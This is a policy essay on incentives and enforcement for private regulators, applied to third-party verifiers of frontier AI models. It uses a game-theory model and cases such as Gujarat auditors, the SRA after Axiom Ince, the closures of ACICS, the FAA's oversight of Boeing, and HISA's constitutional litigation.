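Gujarat's bonus rewarded auditors for agreeing with the back-checks, whether or not they found a violation. *Both eyes open*, by Paolo Bova and two colleagues, uses a game-theory model to show how paying examiners for each violation they catch can fail in a regulatory market.

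Each regulator in the model first decides whether to spend 1 unit of profit on good testing. Regulators that do are high-quality and catch an unsafe company 60 percent of the time, while low-quality regulators catch none. AI companies see which kind of regulator they face before deciding how to behave. Some companies are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others are safe only when they face a high-quality regulator.

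The government cannot observe quality directly, but it can offer a regulator a payment, *g*. Under "bounty incentives," the regulator gets *g* only if it catches an unsafe company. Under "vigilant incentives," the regulator gets *g* from the start but loses the payment if it lets an unsafe company through. The table gives the regulator's profit under each scheme, including the result for *g* = 1.2.

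| How companies behave | Bounty: high quality | Bounty: low quality | Vigilant: high quality | Vigilant: low quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | *g* − 1 = 0.2 | *g* = 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | 0.6*g* − 1 = −0.28 | 0 | 0.36*g* − 1 = −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the regulator is high quality | −1 | 0 | *g* − 1 = 0.2 | 0 |

(The 0.36 is 0.6 × 0.6, apparently because two companies compete in the model and the regulator must catch both to keep its payment.)

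The last row matters most. Under the bounty, a regulator that invests in good testing deters these companies from being unsafe, so it has nobody to catch and loses 1, while a regulator that doesn't invest breaks even. Regulators therefore stop investing, and the companies become unsafe again.

Raising the bounty does not help. At *g* = 2, good testing would earn a profit of 0.2 if companies were always unsafe. Once they noticed the better testing and became safe, the regulator would again lose 1. A bounty pays for catching violations, but the public mostly wants companies not to commit them.

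Vigilant incentives pay regulators for deterrence. When companies respond to quality, a regulator with good testing earns 0.2 and a careless one earns nothing. The payment, *g*, only has to exceed the extra cost of good testing, which is 1 here. But if companies become safe out of habit, a careless regulator earns 1.2 and a careful one 0.2, so regulators relax and some companies eventually start cutting corners again. In the simulations, many regulators, but not all, invested in good testing where it was needed.

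A much larger payment would make regulators more diligent, but *Both eyes open* warns that they would also slow companies down when the risk was small and society would have gained from faster progress. This concern matters less when the dangers fall mainly on outsiders, and the paper's model supports larger payments in those cases.

These results come from a model of 50 regulators and 50 companies that learn by copying their more successful peers. A dozen frontier developers with large legal departments would probably plan further ahead. However, the basic problem with bounties depends only on whether companies can tell how good their regulator is and adjust to it, not on those numbers.

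Letting a regulator keep its fines would reward it for punishing firms, as a bounty would, and would make its income unsteady. The PCAOB's penalties for faulty audits, for example, halved in 2025, to about 4 percent of that year's budget. Its main income is the levy, which does not depend on how many firms it punishes. An AI regulator's main income should be protected in the same way, and its fines should go somewhere that gives neither the regulator nor its parent agency a reason to want more of them.

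A budget can also reward a regulator for finding faults, as a bounty would. In the PCAOB's *Statement on the Adoption of the 2026 Budget*, Christina Ho asked why falling rates of deficient audits should not mean a smaller budget, if rising rates had justified a larger one. That is a fair reply to anyone who used rising rates to argue for more money. But a regulator that loses money whenever its inspections find fewer faults is penalized for deterring them, and it gains by finding more, whether or not they matter.

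### When AI developers choose their verifiers

An AI developer that picks and pays its own verifier is in much the same position as a Gujarat plant before the experiment. It may have more freedom, since California's SB 813 does not require developers to hire a verifier. The six companies that recently promised to hire outside auditors will presumably also choose their own.

AI verifiers may have more to lose than Gujarat's audit firms did. If there are only a few verifiers, each will be well known, and missing a danger could ruin its reputation. Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors in concentrated markets have stronger reasons to protect their reputations, but they cite recent American history as evidence that concern for reputation is not enough without oversight.

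An agency could start by comparing verifiers' fees with the cost of the tests they say they run, a simple check that Gujarat's regulator could have used. If expert testing of a model costs $3 million and a verifier charges $1 million, the verifier is losing money, covering the shortfall with other business, or skipping tests. Other business from the same developer would itself be a conflict of interest.

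The agency could go further by assigning verifiers itself, drawing each one at random from those with no ties to the developer. Drawing a new one every year would waste effort, because each verifier has to learn how the developer trains and protects its models. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors have to do this kind of initial learning. A fixed term of perhaps three years would suit frontier AI, provided the developer could not end it early and had no say in choosing the next verifier.

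Hadfield and Clark's regulatory market is supposed to be driven by developers choosing their verifiers. If the agency assigned verifiers instead, developers could no longer reward them for cheaper or faster methods. The agency could restore some competition by assigning more developers to verifiers that did well on rechecks. Verifiers would then compete for the agency's approval instead of the developers', but this would also concentrate power in the agency. An administration that wanted a particular company treated gently could steer work toward verifiers that complied, which is a good reason to keep assignments random and publish the formula for each verifier's share.

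Central payment is easier to arrange. Developers, or the companies that sell them computing power, could pay a compulsory levy into a pool, and the agency could pay verifiers from it. A flat fee like Gujarat's would work badly. Most of the plants there were textile factories with similar needs, but testing a new frontier model may take far more work than retesting an updated one. The agency should set the fee according to the tests required, before anyone knows the results.

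Paying for accuracy would be the hardest part of the Gujarat scheme to copy for AI. A back-checker in Gujarat could measure the same pollutant at the same pipe as the original auditor, but two teams looking for dangerous abilities in an AI model may reasonably try different things. A bonus for agreeing with the government's testers would discourage verifiers from looking where the government had not. The bonus could instead depend on how well verifiers graded individual test results and whether they found flaws that the agency had planted. A verifier that reported a danger the government's team had missed should get the chance to demonstrate it before losing any money.

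Vigilant incentives could take the form of a fee that the agency holds back for a year or two and keeps if the regulator turns out to have missed something serious. *Both eyes open* assumes that the government discovers every miss, which is far too optimistic for AI. Suppose the government discovers only a fraction *q* of misses, and the payment is *g* times the extra cost of good testing. If companies behave only under a careful regulator, a careless regulator earns *g* × (1 − *q*) on average and a careful one earns *g* − 1, so good testing pays only if *g* is greater than 1/*q*. With the payment of 1.2 in the example above, the government would have to discover more than 83 percent of misses. If it discovered half, the payment would have to be more than twice the extra cost of good testing.

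Suppose a thorough audit costs $2 million more than a superficial one. If rechecks and later incidents exposed half of the problems a verifier missed, the verifier would need to have more than $4 million at stake. If they exposed a tenth, it would need more than $20 million. Few small verifiers could afford to lose that much or wait for it. Paying verifiers well therefore can't replace the government's own testing. When that testing is weaker, each verifier must have more to lose, and fewer firms will want the job.

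A verifier that discovers its own mistake would also be tempted to keep quiet, since reporting it would mean refunding its fee. The agency should let the verifier keep most of the fee if it reports the mistake before anyone else finds it, because an early warning about a model already in use is worth more than the refund.

Even honest audits will change little unless bad results have consequences. A developer that can still release its model on schedule after a bad report has little reason to change, as was true of Gujarat plants that only slightly exceeded the pollution limit.

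## Suspending or withdrawing the license

The heaviest penalty a parent agency can impose on a private regulator is to end its authority. The SEC has never done this to FINRA or NASD, and FERC has never done it to NERC. The Education Department has done it twice to the same college accreditor, because its first attempt failed in court. Agencies more often use lesser penalties, such as binding orders, public censure and short licenses, which are easier to impose and may therefore deter more.

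### The steps from warning to withdrawal

Section 19(h) of the Securities Exchange Act lets the SEC censure a self-regulatory organization (SRO), restrict its activities, suspend its registration for up to 12 months or revoke it. The SEC must first give notice, offer a hearing, and find that the penalty serves the public interest and that the SRO broke the law or its own rules, or failed without a reasonable excuse to make its members comply. It doesn't have to try a light penalty before a heavy one. If it closes a clearing agency, which completes trades between brokers, it can ask a court to appoint a trustee to protect the agency's users, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 15, §78s*. The section doesn't provide for a trustee if the SEC closes FINRA.

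FERC's certification of NERC has no expiry date, but federal regulations require NERC to assess its own performance every five years (eCFR). FERC then takes public comment and reviews the assessment. After a hearing, FERC can fine NERC, suspend or end its certification, or cancel its delegation of work to a regional body (CustomsMobile). NERC filed assessments in July 2019 and July 2024, and FERC ruled on the first six months after it was filed, in its *Order on Five-Year Performance Assessment* (2020). FERC once proposed holding these reviews every three years but dropped the idea in *Electric Reliability Organization Performance Assessments; Withdrawal*. Five years is a long time between reviews, and NERC writes the main document itself, although FERC can audit NERC between reviews.

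The eCFR's *Ongoing review of accrediting organizations*, as it stood in early June 2026, sets out a timetable for CMS to withdraw its approval of a hospital accreditor. CMS first sends a written notice listing the accreditor's failings and allows up to 180 days to fix them. It can then put the accreditor on probation for up to 180 more days. After probation, CMS has 60 days to decide whether to withdraw approval, and a withdrawal takes effect 60 days after CMS publishes it. An accreditor could therefore keep its approval for about 16 months after the first notice. If patients are in immediate danger, CMS can skip these steps and withdraw approval at once.

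The Legal Services Board has the most finely graded powers. The Legal Services Act 2007 lets it set performance targets, issue binding directions, censure a regulator publicly and fine it. In serious cases it can issue an "intervention direction", which transfers a regulator's functions to someone else or to the Board itself. Finally, it can recommend that the Lord Chancellor, a government minister, cancel the regulator's designation.

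| | SEC over FINRA | FERC over NERC | CMS over hospital accreditors | Legal Services Board over legal regulators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the process opens | Notice and a hearing | Five-year review or an audit | Written notice, with up to 180 days to fix problems | Notice and a chance to respond |
| Lesser penalties | Censure, limits on activities, suspension for up to 12 months | Orders to improve, fines, suspension | Probation for up to 180 days | Targets, directions, censure, fines, takeover of functions |
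| Who ends the license | SEC | FERC | CMS | Lord Chancellor, on the Board's recommendation |

The Board must show that milder powers would be inadequate before it takes over a regulator's functions or recommends cancellation. It can use targets, directions and censure in any order. A direction can require only steps the regulator already has the power to take. If the regulator disobeys a direction, the Board can go to the High Court.

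### Axiom Ince and the middle steps

Axiom Ince was an English law firm that grew quickly by buying other firms. When it stopped trading in October 2023, about £60 million of its clients' money was missing and about 1,400 people lost their jobs. Its owner had also been its compliance officer for legal practice, finance and money laundering, according to the Legal Services Board's *LSB orders SRA actions after £60m client money loss at Axiom Ince*.

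The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) was responsible for supervising the firm. The Board commissioned an independent review of the SRA's actions. The Board's case against the SRA soon grew to cover two more failed firms, SSB Group and PM Law.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | Axiom Ince stops trading |
| October 29, 2024 | The Board publishes the independent review and starts enforcement |
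| November 29, 2024 | It sends a warning notice with draft directions |
| May 27, 2025 | It issues the directions, with 12 months to comply |
| February 2026 | PM Law collapses |
| March 5, 2026 | The Board censures the SRA over SSB and orders it to set performance targets |
| September 2026 | The Board keeps the directions in place and announces further targets |

The directions required the SRA to look for risks more actively, especially in mergers and acquisitions, to protect clients' money better, and to tighten controls where one person both owns a firm and runs its compliance. The SRA had to report progress every three months. The Board took almost six months to move from the warning notice to the directions, partly because the act required it to consult the Lord Chancellor, the competition authority, a consumer panel and the head of the judiciary. Including the year spent on the review,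 the SRA received its first binding order 19 months after the firm closed.

The directions changed how the SRA worked, but it is less clear that they protected anyone. Berkeley Partnership's *LSB directions independent assurance review report*, which the SRA commissioned, found that the SRA had largely carried out its plan. But the plan was a list of actions, and the review found too little evidence that they had produced better results.

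PM Law had meanwhile collapsed, with the loss of roughly £40 million of clients' money. A law firm's review of that case found weaknesses like those in the Axiom Ince case, some of which the SRA had known about since 2023. This suggests that the SRA could mark most of its plan as complete while still missing the kind of firm the plan was meant to catch. It does not prove that the directions failed, since PM Law's troubles may have begun before them.

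The Board responded by asking for evidence of results. In *LSB intensifies action to improve SRA performance and protect consumers*, it required more frequent independent checks. It had just approved an increase in what the SRA could invest, but said it would not judge success by whether the SRA had spent the extra money. It also criticized the SRA's board for poor leadership but noted that the LSB has no power to choose that board's members.

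The SRA's targets show how hard it is to specify results. One measure has to rise to 60, 70 and then 80 percent over three reporting periods, but the SRA says in *SRA performance targets 2026* (2026) that this depends on "manageable volumes" of misconduct reports. If reports surge because more firms are misbehaving, the SRA can use this condition to excuse missing the target.

In November 2026, the SRA conceded in a draft strategy that its approach had been "too reactive and narrow" to spot emerging risks early (Neil Rose, *SRA sets out plan for "comprehensive regulatory supervision function"*, 2026). The SRA now plans to supervise risky firms before anyone complains. Sustained pressure from the Board probably contributed to this change, though a new chief executive was also remaking the organization.

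A government-commissioned review found in July 2026 that the Board itself had "lost its way." Rose (2026), in *Mixed response to government review of legal services regulation*, reports that the Board accepted all the recommendations, including a sharper focus on supervising the regulators.

### ACICS, closed twice

The Accrediting Council for Independent Colleges and Schools (ACICS) mostly accredited for-profit colleges in the United States. It still accredited two of its largest clients, Corinthian Colleges and ITT Technical Institute, when they collapsed in 2015 and 2016 amid accusations of fraud.

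In June 2016, the Education Department's advisory panel voted 10 to 3 to end ACICS's recognition. Staff had found that ACICS failed 21 criteria and could not meet them within a year. A senior official agreed in September, ACICS appealed, and Secretary John King withdrew recognition on December 12. ACICS then accredited 237 colleges with about 361,000 students, by Higher Ed Dive's count. The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Education’s Withdrawal of Its Recognition of ACICS* gives a broader count of about 900 locations and 600,000 students.

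By law, the colleges could keep receiving federal student aid for up to 18 months, until June 12, 2018, while they looked for another accreditor. They had ten days to accept new conditions and 30 days to submit plans for students to finish elsewhere if the college closed. Colleges that fell behind faced tighter conditions. For instance, a college with no application under way after 180 days could not use federal aid for newly enrolled students. Department officials thought that only five or six of the other 37 accreditors could feasibly take ACICS's colleges.

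The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, traced what had happened to them by the deadline.

| Outcome by June 12, 2018 | Colleges | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accredited by another body | 111 | 43% |
| Closed | 61 | 24% |
| No new accreditor | 85 | 33% |

The 85 colleges in the last row enrolled just under 111,000 students and had received $772 million in federal aid in one year. Most had reached the last stage of another accreditor's review but had not been approved. One accreditor had accepted only 3 of its 44 applicants from ACICS. It rejected Virginia College, where 31 of 33 campuses fell below the accreditor's minimum rates for graduation and job placement.

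The deadline never took effect. On March 23, 2018, a federal judge held that King should have considered more than 36,000 pages of relevant material before deciding. Secretary Betsy DeVos then restored ACICS's recognition retroactively to December 2016, according to Cooley's *ACICS recognition reinstated* (2018), and the 85 colleges kept their access to aid. Department staff had drafted a report finding that ACICS did not meet 57 of 93 criteria. ACICS disputed the findings, and DeVos did not use the report in her review. The department's Office of Inspector General later concluded that the department's rules and the court's order allowed this procedure. In November 2018, DeVos found that ACICS met 19 of the 21 disputed criteria and gave it 12 months to meet the other two, which covered conflicts of interest and the competence of its inspectors.

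In 2020, *USA Today* investigated Reagan National University, an ACICS-accredited institution in South Dakota, and could not verify that it had any students, teachers or classrooms. Department staff again recommended withdrawing recognition in January 2021, and the advisory panel agreed in March. After ACICS appealed again, the department ended its recognition for good on August 19, 2022. The 27 colleges ACICS still accredited, which had nearly 5,000 students, got another 18 months. ACICS announced in September that it would dissolve.

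Between the two withdrawals, ACICS lost almost 90 percent of its colleges and almost 99 percent of its students. Most of these losses followed the first withdrawal, which a court sent back to the department, so a credible threat of closure had much of the effect of closure. The department could then close ACICS in 2022 with little disruption because hardly anyone still depended on it.

Closing a lax regulator helps less when its clients can move to another one. The colleges that ACICS had accredited did not necessarily end up under better supervision. *On to the Next*, by Robinson and Klebs, found 131 of them still operating in 2022, 52 of which had moved to a single accreditor that also has a poor record. For nearly 60 percent of those with usable data, students' extra earnings did not repay what they had spent.

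### Fewer certifiers and shorter licenses

The European Union responded to lax certification of medical devices by reassessing every certifier. PIP, a French company, had filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone, and hundreds of thousands of women had received them by the time French authorities stopped sales in 2010. A German certifier, TÜV Rheinland, had approved PIP's quality system. It announced its inspections in advance, which gave PIP time to hide the silicone.

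Until 2013, each certifier answered mainly to its own country's authority. Joint teams from the European Commission and several countries then began reassessing them, and over about five years their number fell from roughly 80 to fewer than 60. Some lost their designation, and others gave it up or narrowed the range of devices they handled, but TÜV Rheinland still certifies devices.

A 2017 law then made every certifier reapply under stricter rules, and only about 20 had qualified when it took effect in May 2021. Manufacturers could not get all their devices recertified in time, so in 2023 the EU postponed the deadlines for existing devices, in some cases to the end of 2028. The stricter rules may well have improved the certifiers, but they also left many devices on sale for years with certificates issued under the old rules.

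The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has used shorter licenses. It lets Boeing employees approve parts of the company's designs on its behalf, which drew heavy criticism after the 737 MAX crashes. In 2022, Boeing asked the FAA to renew this authority for five years, but the FAA renewed it for three, and in 2025 for another three. The FAA has also taken back single tasks. It stopped Boeing from issuing the final safety certificates for individual 737 MAX planes in 2019 and for 787s in 2022. In September 2025, it let Boeing resume this work in alternate weeks. FAA inspectors did the work in the other weeks, which also let the agency compare Boeing's work with theirs.

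A license with an expiration date lapses if the agency does nothing. Boeing's authority works this way and ends unless the FAA renews it, whereas NERC keeps its certification unless FERC acts. The FAA could hardly let Boeing's authority lapse, though, because Boeing would struggle to keep building planes. Realistically, a short renewal penalizes Boeing with an earlier review and some public embarrassment, and it creates extra work for the FAA.

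### Why a large threat may deter little

Suppose a private regulator gains *G* by drifting, perhaps in fees from grateful clients. The parent agency detects the drift with probability *p*, acts on what it detects with probability *a*, and then imposes a loss *L*. The expected penalty is *p* × *a* × *L*, so drift pays when

*G* > *p* × *a* × *L*

An agency that can only close the regulator might impose a loss of 100 but be willing to do so in only 1 percent of the cases it detects. Another agency might have a penalty of 10 that it uses in half the cases it detects. In the table, both agencies are assumed to detect drift 30 percent of the time.

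| | Loss (*L*) | Chance the agency acts (*a*) | Expected penalty at *p* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing the regulator | 100 | 0.01 | 0.3 |
| A smaller penalty | 10 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The smaller penalty deters five times as much at any value of *p*. If the regulator gained 1 from drifting, the smaller penalty would stop it, but the threat of closure would not. To deter as much as the smaller penalty, the first agency would have to close the regulator in one in 20 detected cases.

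The two penalties also work better together. Suppose the second agency closes one in ten of the regulators that fail to improve after the smaller penalty. A regulator that never improves then faces an expected loss, before multiplying by *p*, of 0.5 × 10 from the smaller penalty plus 0.5 × 0.1 × 100 from closure. The total is 10, compared with 1 under the agency that can only close regulators. A record of ignored orders also makes the later closure easier to defend, and the English law more or less requires such a record.

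A fine on a regulator might cost the people who made the mistakes nothing. If the Legal Services Board fined the SRA, the money would come largely from solicitors' fees, and a fine on NERC would probably be passed on to electricity customers. Censure takes no money from anyone, but it names the organization, and board members care about their reputations, so it may deter them more than a fine would.

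Delay also weakens a penalty. Almost six years passed between ACICS's first loss of recognition and its final one. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, a $100 loss six years from now is equivalent to a loss of about $56 today, and executives who expect to leave before then may ignore it.

The formula fits best when a regulator is lenient on purpose. FINRA probably gained nothing by failing to label brokerages "restricted," and a regulator that becomes lax through inattention is not weighing gains against penalties. Ordering it to do a specific thing by a specific date would then help more than a larger fine.

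### Closing the only regulator

A government is less likely to withdraw a regulator's license the more disruption this would cause. When the Education Department closed ACICS, a third of its colleges could not find a new accreditor, even though others existed. If the SEC closed FINRA, every brokerage would be in that position. The SEC would have to hire thousands of people, most of them from FINRA, or set up a successor with much the same staff. A threat to close FINRA is therefore hardly credible unless FINRA's failings do more harm than closing it would.

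English law sets out in advance ways to reduce the disruption. After a cancellation, the Lord Chancellor can transfer lawyers to another regulator, or to the Legal Services Board itself, if both they and the new regulator consent. Fees they have already paid can be transferred too. *Cancellation of approval*, the relevant part of the 2007 act, also lets the Board ask the old regulator for help and apply for a warrant to search its premises and copy its records. But the Board has only a few dozen staff, and the SRA regulates well over 100,000 solicitors, so the transfer would be very hard to carry out.

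Removing part of a regulator's work is easier than removing all of it. The Lord Chancellor can cancel a regulator's designation for a single legal activity, such as probate, and leave its other designations in place. NERC's regional structure allows something similar. Two of its original eight regional bodies gave up their enforcement work in 2018 and 2019, and the power companies they oversaw moved to neighboring regions without any gap in the national standards. Both departures were negotiated rather than punitive, but they showed that enforcement work can be transferred from one body to another.

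The government could also require a sole regulator to keep a plan for its own replacement, similar to the plans large banks have had to keep since the 2008 financial crisis. The plan would list the staff, records, software and contracts that a successor needs, and the parent agency could rehearse handing over one program. These steps would make the threat of even a partial closure more believable.

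### What happens to certificates and deployed models

When a verifier loses its license, the models it has certified are still in use. The agency has to decide whether their certificates lapse, move to another verifier, stay valid only if the models pass new tests, or come under the agency's control. If it has not decided this in advance, it will hesitate to withdraw any license.

If all of a verifier's certificates expired as soon as the agency closed it, developers would have a strong reason to avoid lax verifiers. But a popular model might serve hospitals, banks and millions of other users who had done nothing wrong. If closing a verifier meant switching off such a model, the agency would rarely do it, and *a* in the formula would fall toward zero. If certificates instead ran to their normal end, the agency could close a verifier easily, but developers could keep relying on tests that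 the agency no longer trusted.

Most existing systems allow time to move to a new certifier when the old one loses its approval. A hospital keeps its Medicare status for 180 days if it applies to another accreditor within 60 days. Otherwise, a state agency takes over its oversight. In the EU, a medical device's certificate remains valid for up to nine months, with possible extensions, if the national authority confirms that the device has no safety problem and another certifier accepts responsibility for it in writing. The extra time doesn't apply to certificates that the old certifier should never have issued. The EU AI Act has almost the same rule.

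The eighteen-month grace period that colleges get would be far too long for AI. OpenAI released GPT-5 and two successors within about four months, so a model could spend its whole useful life under a certificate from a verifier that has closed. Ninety days might be reasonable for models already in use. New models should get no grace period, because delaying their release would not disrupt any existing users.

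Transfer also depends on whether the other verifiers have enough capacity. Suppose four verifiers each serve three developers and the agency closes one. If the other three take one client each, their work grows by a third, which is manageable with some hiring. If the closed verifier had served six of the twelve developers and the others two each, the others would have to double their work within 90 days. They might rush the tests or hire the closed verifier's staff, who could bring its practices with them. The agency could prevent this by capping each verifier's share of the market before any of them fails.

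A new verifier should check the old verifier's work before adopting its certificate. How much it needs to retest depends on why the old verifier lost its license. If the old verifier ran out of money, its past work may be sound, and checking its records might be enough. If it falsified results or let developers edit its findings, the agency should treat all the certificates it issued as doubtful.

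If a closed verifier had certified ten models still in use and the agency could retest one every three weeks, retesting them all would take 30 weeks. The agency should therefore start with the most capable models and those whose original tests look weakest, and skip any that the developer agrees to retire. Developers should pay for the new tests, which would give them some reason to choose a careful verifier even though their models could stay in use if it closed.

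While they wait, models could run under conditions that tighten if the developer falls behind, like the conditions the Education Department set for colleges. A developer might have to sign with a new verifier within 30 days and hand over its preserved copy of the model and the full test records. If it missed that deadline, it could no longer add users or give the model new tools. If it missed the 90-day deadline, it would have to block the riskiest uses, such as advanced biology, or withdraw the model.

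These conditions work only for models that the developer runs on its own computers. If the developer has published the weights, the agency can warn users and order large hosting companies to stop offering the model, but copies will remain in circulation. This is a reason to require a second verifier's approval before any release of weights, so that the decision never depends on a single verifier's license. The agency could control models that a developer uses only internally, but it might not know about them, so the deadlines should cover those models explicitly.

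Some developers will find no verifier that will take them, like the 85 colleges. Some will have unsafe models, and others will be turned away because the remaining verifiers are full or fear the liability. The agency needs its own testers to tell which developers are which. It could take over the closed verifier's work for a few months, employ its competent staff and then pass its clients on. If the country had only one verifier, the agency's only other option would be to build a replacement.

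The agency would also have to secure the verifier's files, which would include unannounced test questions, developers' confidential evidence and perhaps methods for getting past safeguards. A bankrupt verifier's creditors might try to sell these files, and its staff might take them to a developer. In England, the Board can seek a warrant for a regulator's records only once an intervention direction is in force or the regulator has lost its designation. That could be too late, because someone can copy files in minutes. An AI agency should be able to take custody of a verifier's files on the day it suspends the license.

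Finally, a verifier might regain its license, as the college accreditor ACICS did. When Education Secretary Betsy DeVos restored ACICS, colleges that other accreditors had refused to approve kept their federal aid. If a model fails a retest by one verifier, an AI agency should not let it return to use just because another verifier has regained its license.

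## Appeals, direct enforcement and what the US Constitution requires

A broker punished by FINRA can appeal to a panel inside FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. Power companies and racehorse trainers have similar routes of appeal. These appeals protect people from unfair penalties and help determine whether the arrangement is legal. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, a rule that US courts draw from the Constitution, a private body may use government power only under a public agency's authority and supervision. Courts disagree about how much supervision the doctrine requires.

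### Three routes of appeal

In *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*, Judge Duncan (2026) gives an example of what a private enforcer can do before any official gets involved. Two weeks after HISA's ban on a substance took effect, its investigators searched a veterinarian's trailer and found two buckets of it. HISA fined him $5,000 and barred him from practice for 14 months, even though it accepted that he had bought the substance long before the ban, forgotten about it and never tried to use it on a horse.

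A contractor, the Horseracing Integrity and Welfare Unit, investigates and charges doping cases for HISA. FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026) explains that a person who contests a charge goes to an arbitrator chosen jointly by HISA and the contractor. The arbitrator's ruling counts as HISA's final decision. An FTC administrative law judge then considers the case afresh. The FTC's commissioners can also consider it afresh and hear new evidence, or they can decline to take it, as they did with the veterinarian's case. After that, the only remaining appeal is to a federal court. The penalty applies throughout unless the judge or the commissioners suspend it, so a 14-month ban could end before the appeals are decided.

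FINRA's process gives the accused more protection at the start. A hearing panel decides the case, and an appeal goes to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council, which reviews the case afresh and can raise the penalty as well as lower it. The penalty normally doesn't take effect until the council decides. The SEC then reviews the record independently and can reduce or cancel the penalty but not increase it. Under FINRA's rules, an appeal to the SEC pauses fines and suspensions, but a firm that FINRA has expelled or a broker it has barred must ask the SEC for a stay.

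A power company can contest a penalty before a regional panel and then before NERC. As with NERC's other penalties, FERC then receives the case automatically, and the penalty cannot take effect before the 31st day. The company has 30 days to ask for a review, but asking does not extend the delay unless FERC orders it. FERC may rely on NERC's record instead of holding a new hearing, but the statute does not require it to defer to NERC's judgment.

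| | FINRA | NERC | HISA (doping cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last decision inside the private body | National Adjudicatory Council | NERC | Arbitrator |
| Who reviews it for the government | SEC | FERC | FTC judge, then the commissioners if they choose |
| Does the government look afresh? | Yes, at FINRA's record | Yes, often at NERC's record | Yes, and it can hear new evidence |
| Is the penalty paused during that review? | Fines and suspensions are; bars and expulsions are not | Until the 31st day, then only if FERC orders it | Only if the judge or the FTC orders it |

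In all three systems, the reviewing court accepts the agency's factual findings if substantial evidence supports them, and decides questions of law for itself. The parent agency's review is therefore usually the last chance to dispute the facts.

Many cases never get that far because the accused settles. HISA fined one person $55,000 and banned them for 48 months. The person appealed to the FTC but then settled with HISA, and the settlement ended the FTC's review. People who settle with FINRA give up their right to appeal to the SEC, but NERC's settlements still go to FERC.

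### When the agency prosecutes a firm itself

Appeals can correct a penalty that is too harsh, but they can't correct a private regulator's failure to bring a case, because there is no penalty to appeal. To address that failure, the parent agency needs a step-in power, which lets it act against a firm directly when the private regulator does not.

The SEC has strong direct enforcement powers. It can investigate any brokerage, demand documents, sue, and suspend or revoke the firm's registration, whether or not FINRA has acted. It can also enforce FINRA's own rules, but under the Exchange Act only if FINRA seems unable or unwilling to act, or the public interest requires it. The Supreme Court held in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) that when the SEC seeks fines for fraud, it must sue in a federal court, where the defendant can have a jury.

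Section 215(e) of the Federal Power Act lets FERC fine a company and order it to comply with a reliability standard, after notice and a chance for a hearing. FERC does not have to wait for NERC. The two jointly investigated a 2008 blackout in Florida, and Florida Power & Light agreed in 2009 to pay $25 million.

The FTC has almost no comparable power in horseracing. The racing act gives HISA the power to issue subpoenas, punish violations and sue. The main exception is deceptive sales of horses, such as hiding from a buyer that a horse has had a banned drug. In those cases, HISA can only recommend that the FTC bring a case. If HISA ignored doping at an influential stable, the FTC could rewrite HISA's rules but could not use the racing act to charge the stable.

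Direct enforcement also makes it less useful for a firm to capture its private regulator, since the government may still bring a case against the firm. However, it duplicates some work, and a firm may have to answer two investigations of the same conduct. An AI agency could use this power well only if it had its own access to records and models. Otherwise, a private regulator that did not want a case could prevent one by not collecting evidence.

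### From coal prices to horseshoes

The doctrine took shape in two Supreme Court cases about coal. A 1935 law let the producers of two-thirds of the country's coal, together with representatives of most of the miners, set maximum working hours for the whole industry. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Court struck this down because it gave some companies power over others whose interests might be opposed to theirs. Congress tried again with boards of coal producers that could only propose minimum prices, which a government commission could approve, reject or change. The Court upheld that system in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940) because the boards "function subordinately" to the commission and the commission set the prices.

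Lower courts then upheld the SEC's arrangement with FINRA's predecessor in several cases between 1952 and 1982. These rulings help FINRA less than they seem to because, as Duncan points out, they dealt mainly with rulemaking, and none addressed a claim that private enforcement unlawfully delegates executive power.

The horseracing cases began with rulemaking too. When people objected to HISA's limits on horseshoes, the FTC told them it had no power to question HISA's choice, because it could not yet rewrite HISA's rules. In November 2022, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi (the Fifth Circuit) held that the FTC's lack of power made the private body the real lawmaker. Congress amended the act the following month.

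The amendment settled the argument over rulemaking, at least in the lower courts. The Sixth Circuit upheld the amended act in 2023, and the Fifth and Eighth Circuits agreed on the rulemaking question in 2024. The plaintiffs objected that HISA still drafts the rules and that a bad rule could bind them until the FTC changed it. The Fifth Circuit answered that drafting was never the problem, and that the FTC could delay a rule's effective date while it considered changes.

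FERC cannot rewrite NERC's standards, but the arrangement is probably constitutional because FERC can refuse any standard it finds contrary to the public interest. The FTC's position was originally weaker because it had to approve rules even if it thought them unwise.

### The dispute over enforcement

The courts split over HISA's power to investigate and punish. The Sixth Circuit upheld this part of the act in 2023. In July 2024, the Fifth Circuit held that it was unconstitutional on its face, meaning in every situation it could apply to. Two months later, the Eighth Circuit upheld it, with one judge dissenting in part.

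Duncan compares HISA to a club of car enthusiasts that a city allows to clock speeding drivers with radar guns, pull them over and ticket them. The club enforces the speed limit even if the police department and the mayor can cancel the fines. By the time the FTC reviews a penalty, HISA may have searched a barn, demanded records and held a hearing without any official's approval. HISA can also ask a court for an injunction, and the act gives the FTC no part in that decision.

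The government's best counterexample, in *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (Solicitor General Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026), is a hypothetical jockey whom HISA punishes for striking a horse too often with a riding crop. HISA's evidence is a video of the race. An FTC judge can watch the same video and decide afresh, so HISA's decision amounts to a recommendation. A law survives a facial challenge if some of its applications are valid, so one such case would be enough to defeat the challenge.

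The crop example is persuasive about the finding, but less so about the penalty. A recommendation has no effect until someone accepts it, while HISA's suspension can stop the jockey from riding before the FTC has seen the video. The example would be much stronger if penalties took effect only after review. The radar-gun comparison also leaves out who writes the rules for stopping drivers, which matters because the FTC can control HISA's rules on searches and subpoenas in advance.

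Much of the disagreement between the two circuits is about how far the FTC's rules could limit HISA's enforcement. The Sixth Circuit thought the FTC could use its rulemaking power to limit every part of that enforcement, and that this was enough to make the act constitutional. The Fifth Circuit replied that Congress had assigned investigations and lawsuits to HISA, and an agency cannot change that assignment by rule. The safe course for a new law is to give the agency control over investigations in the statute itself.

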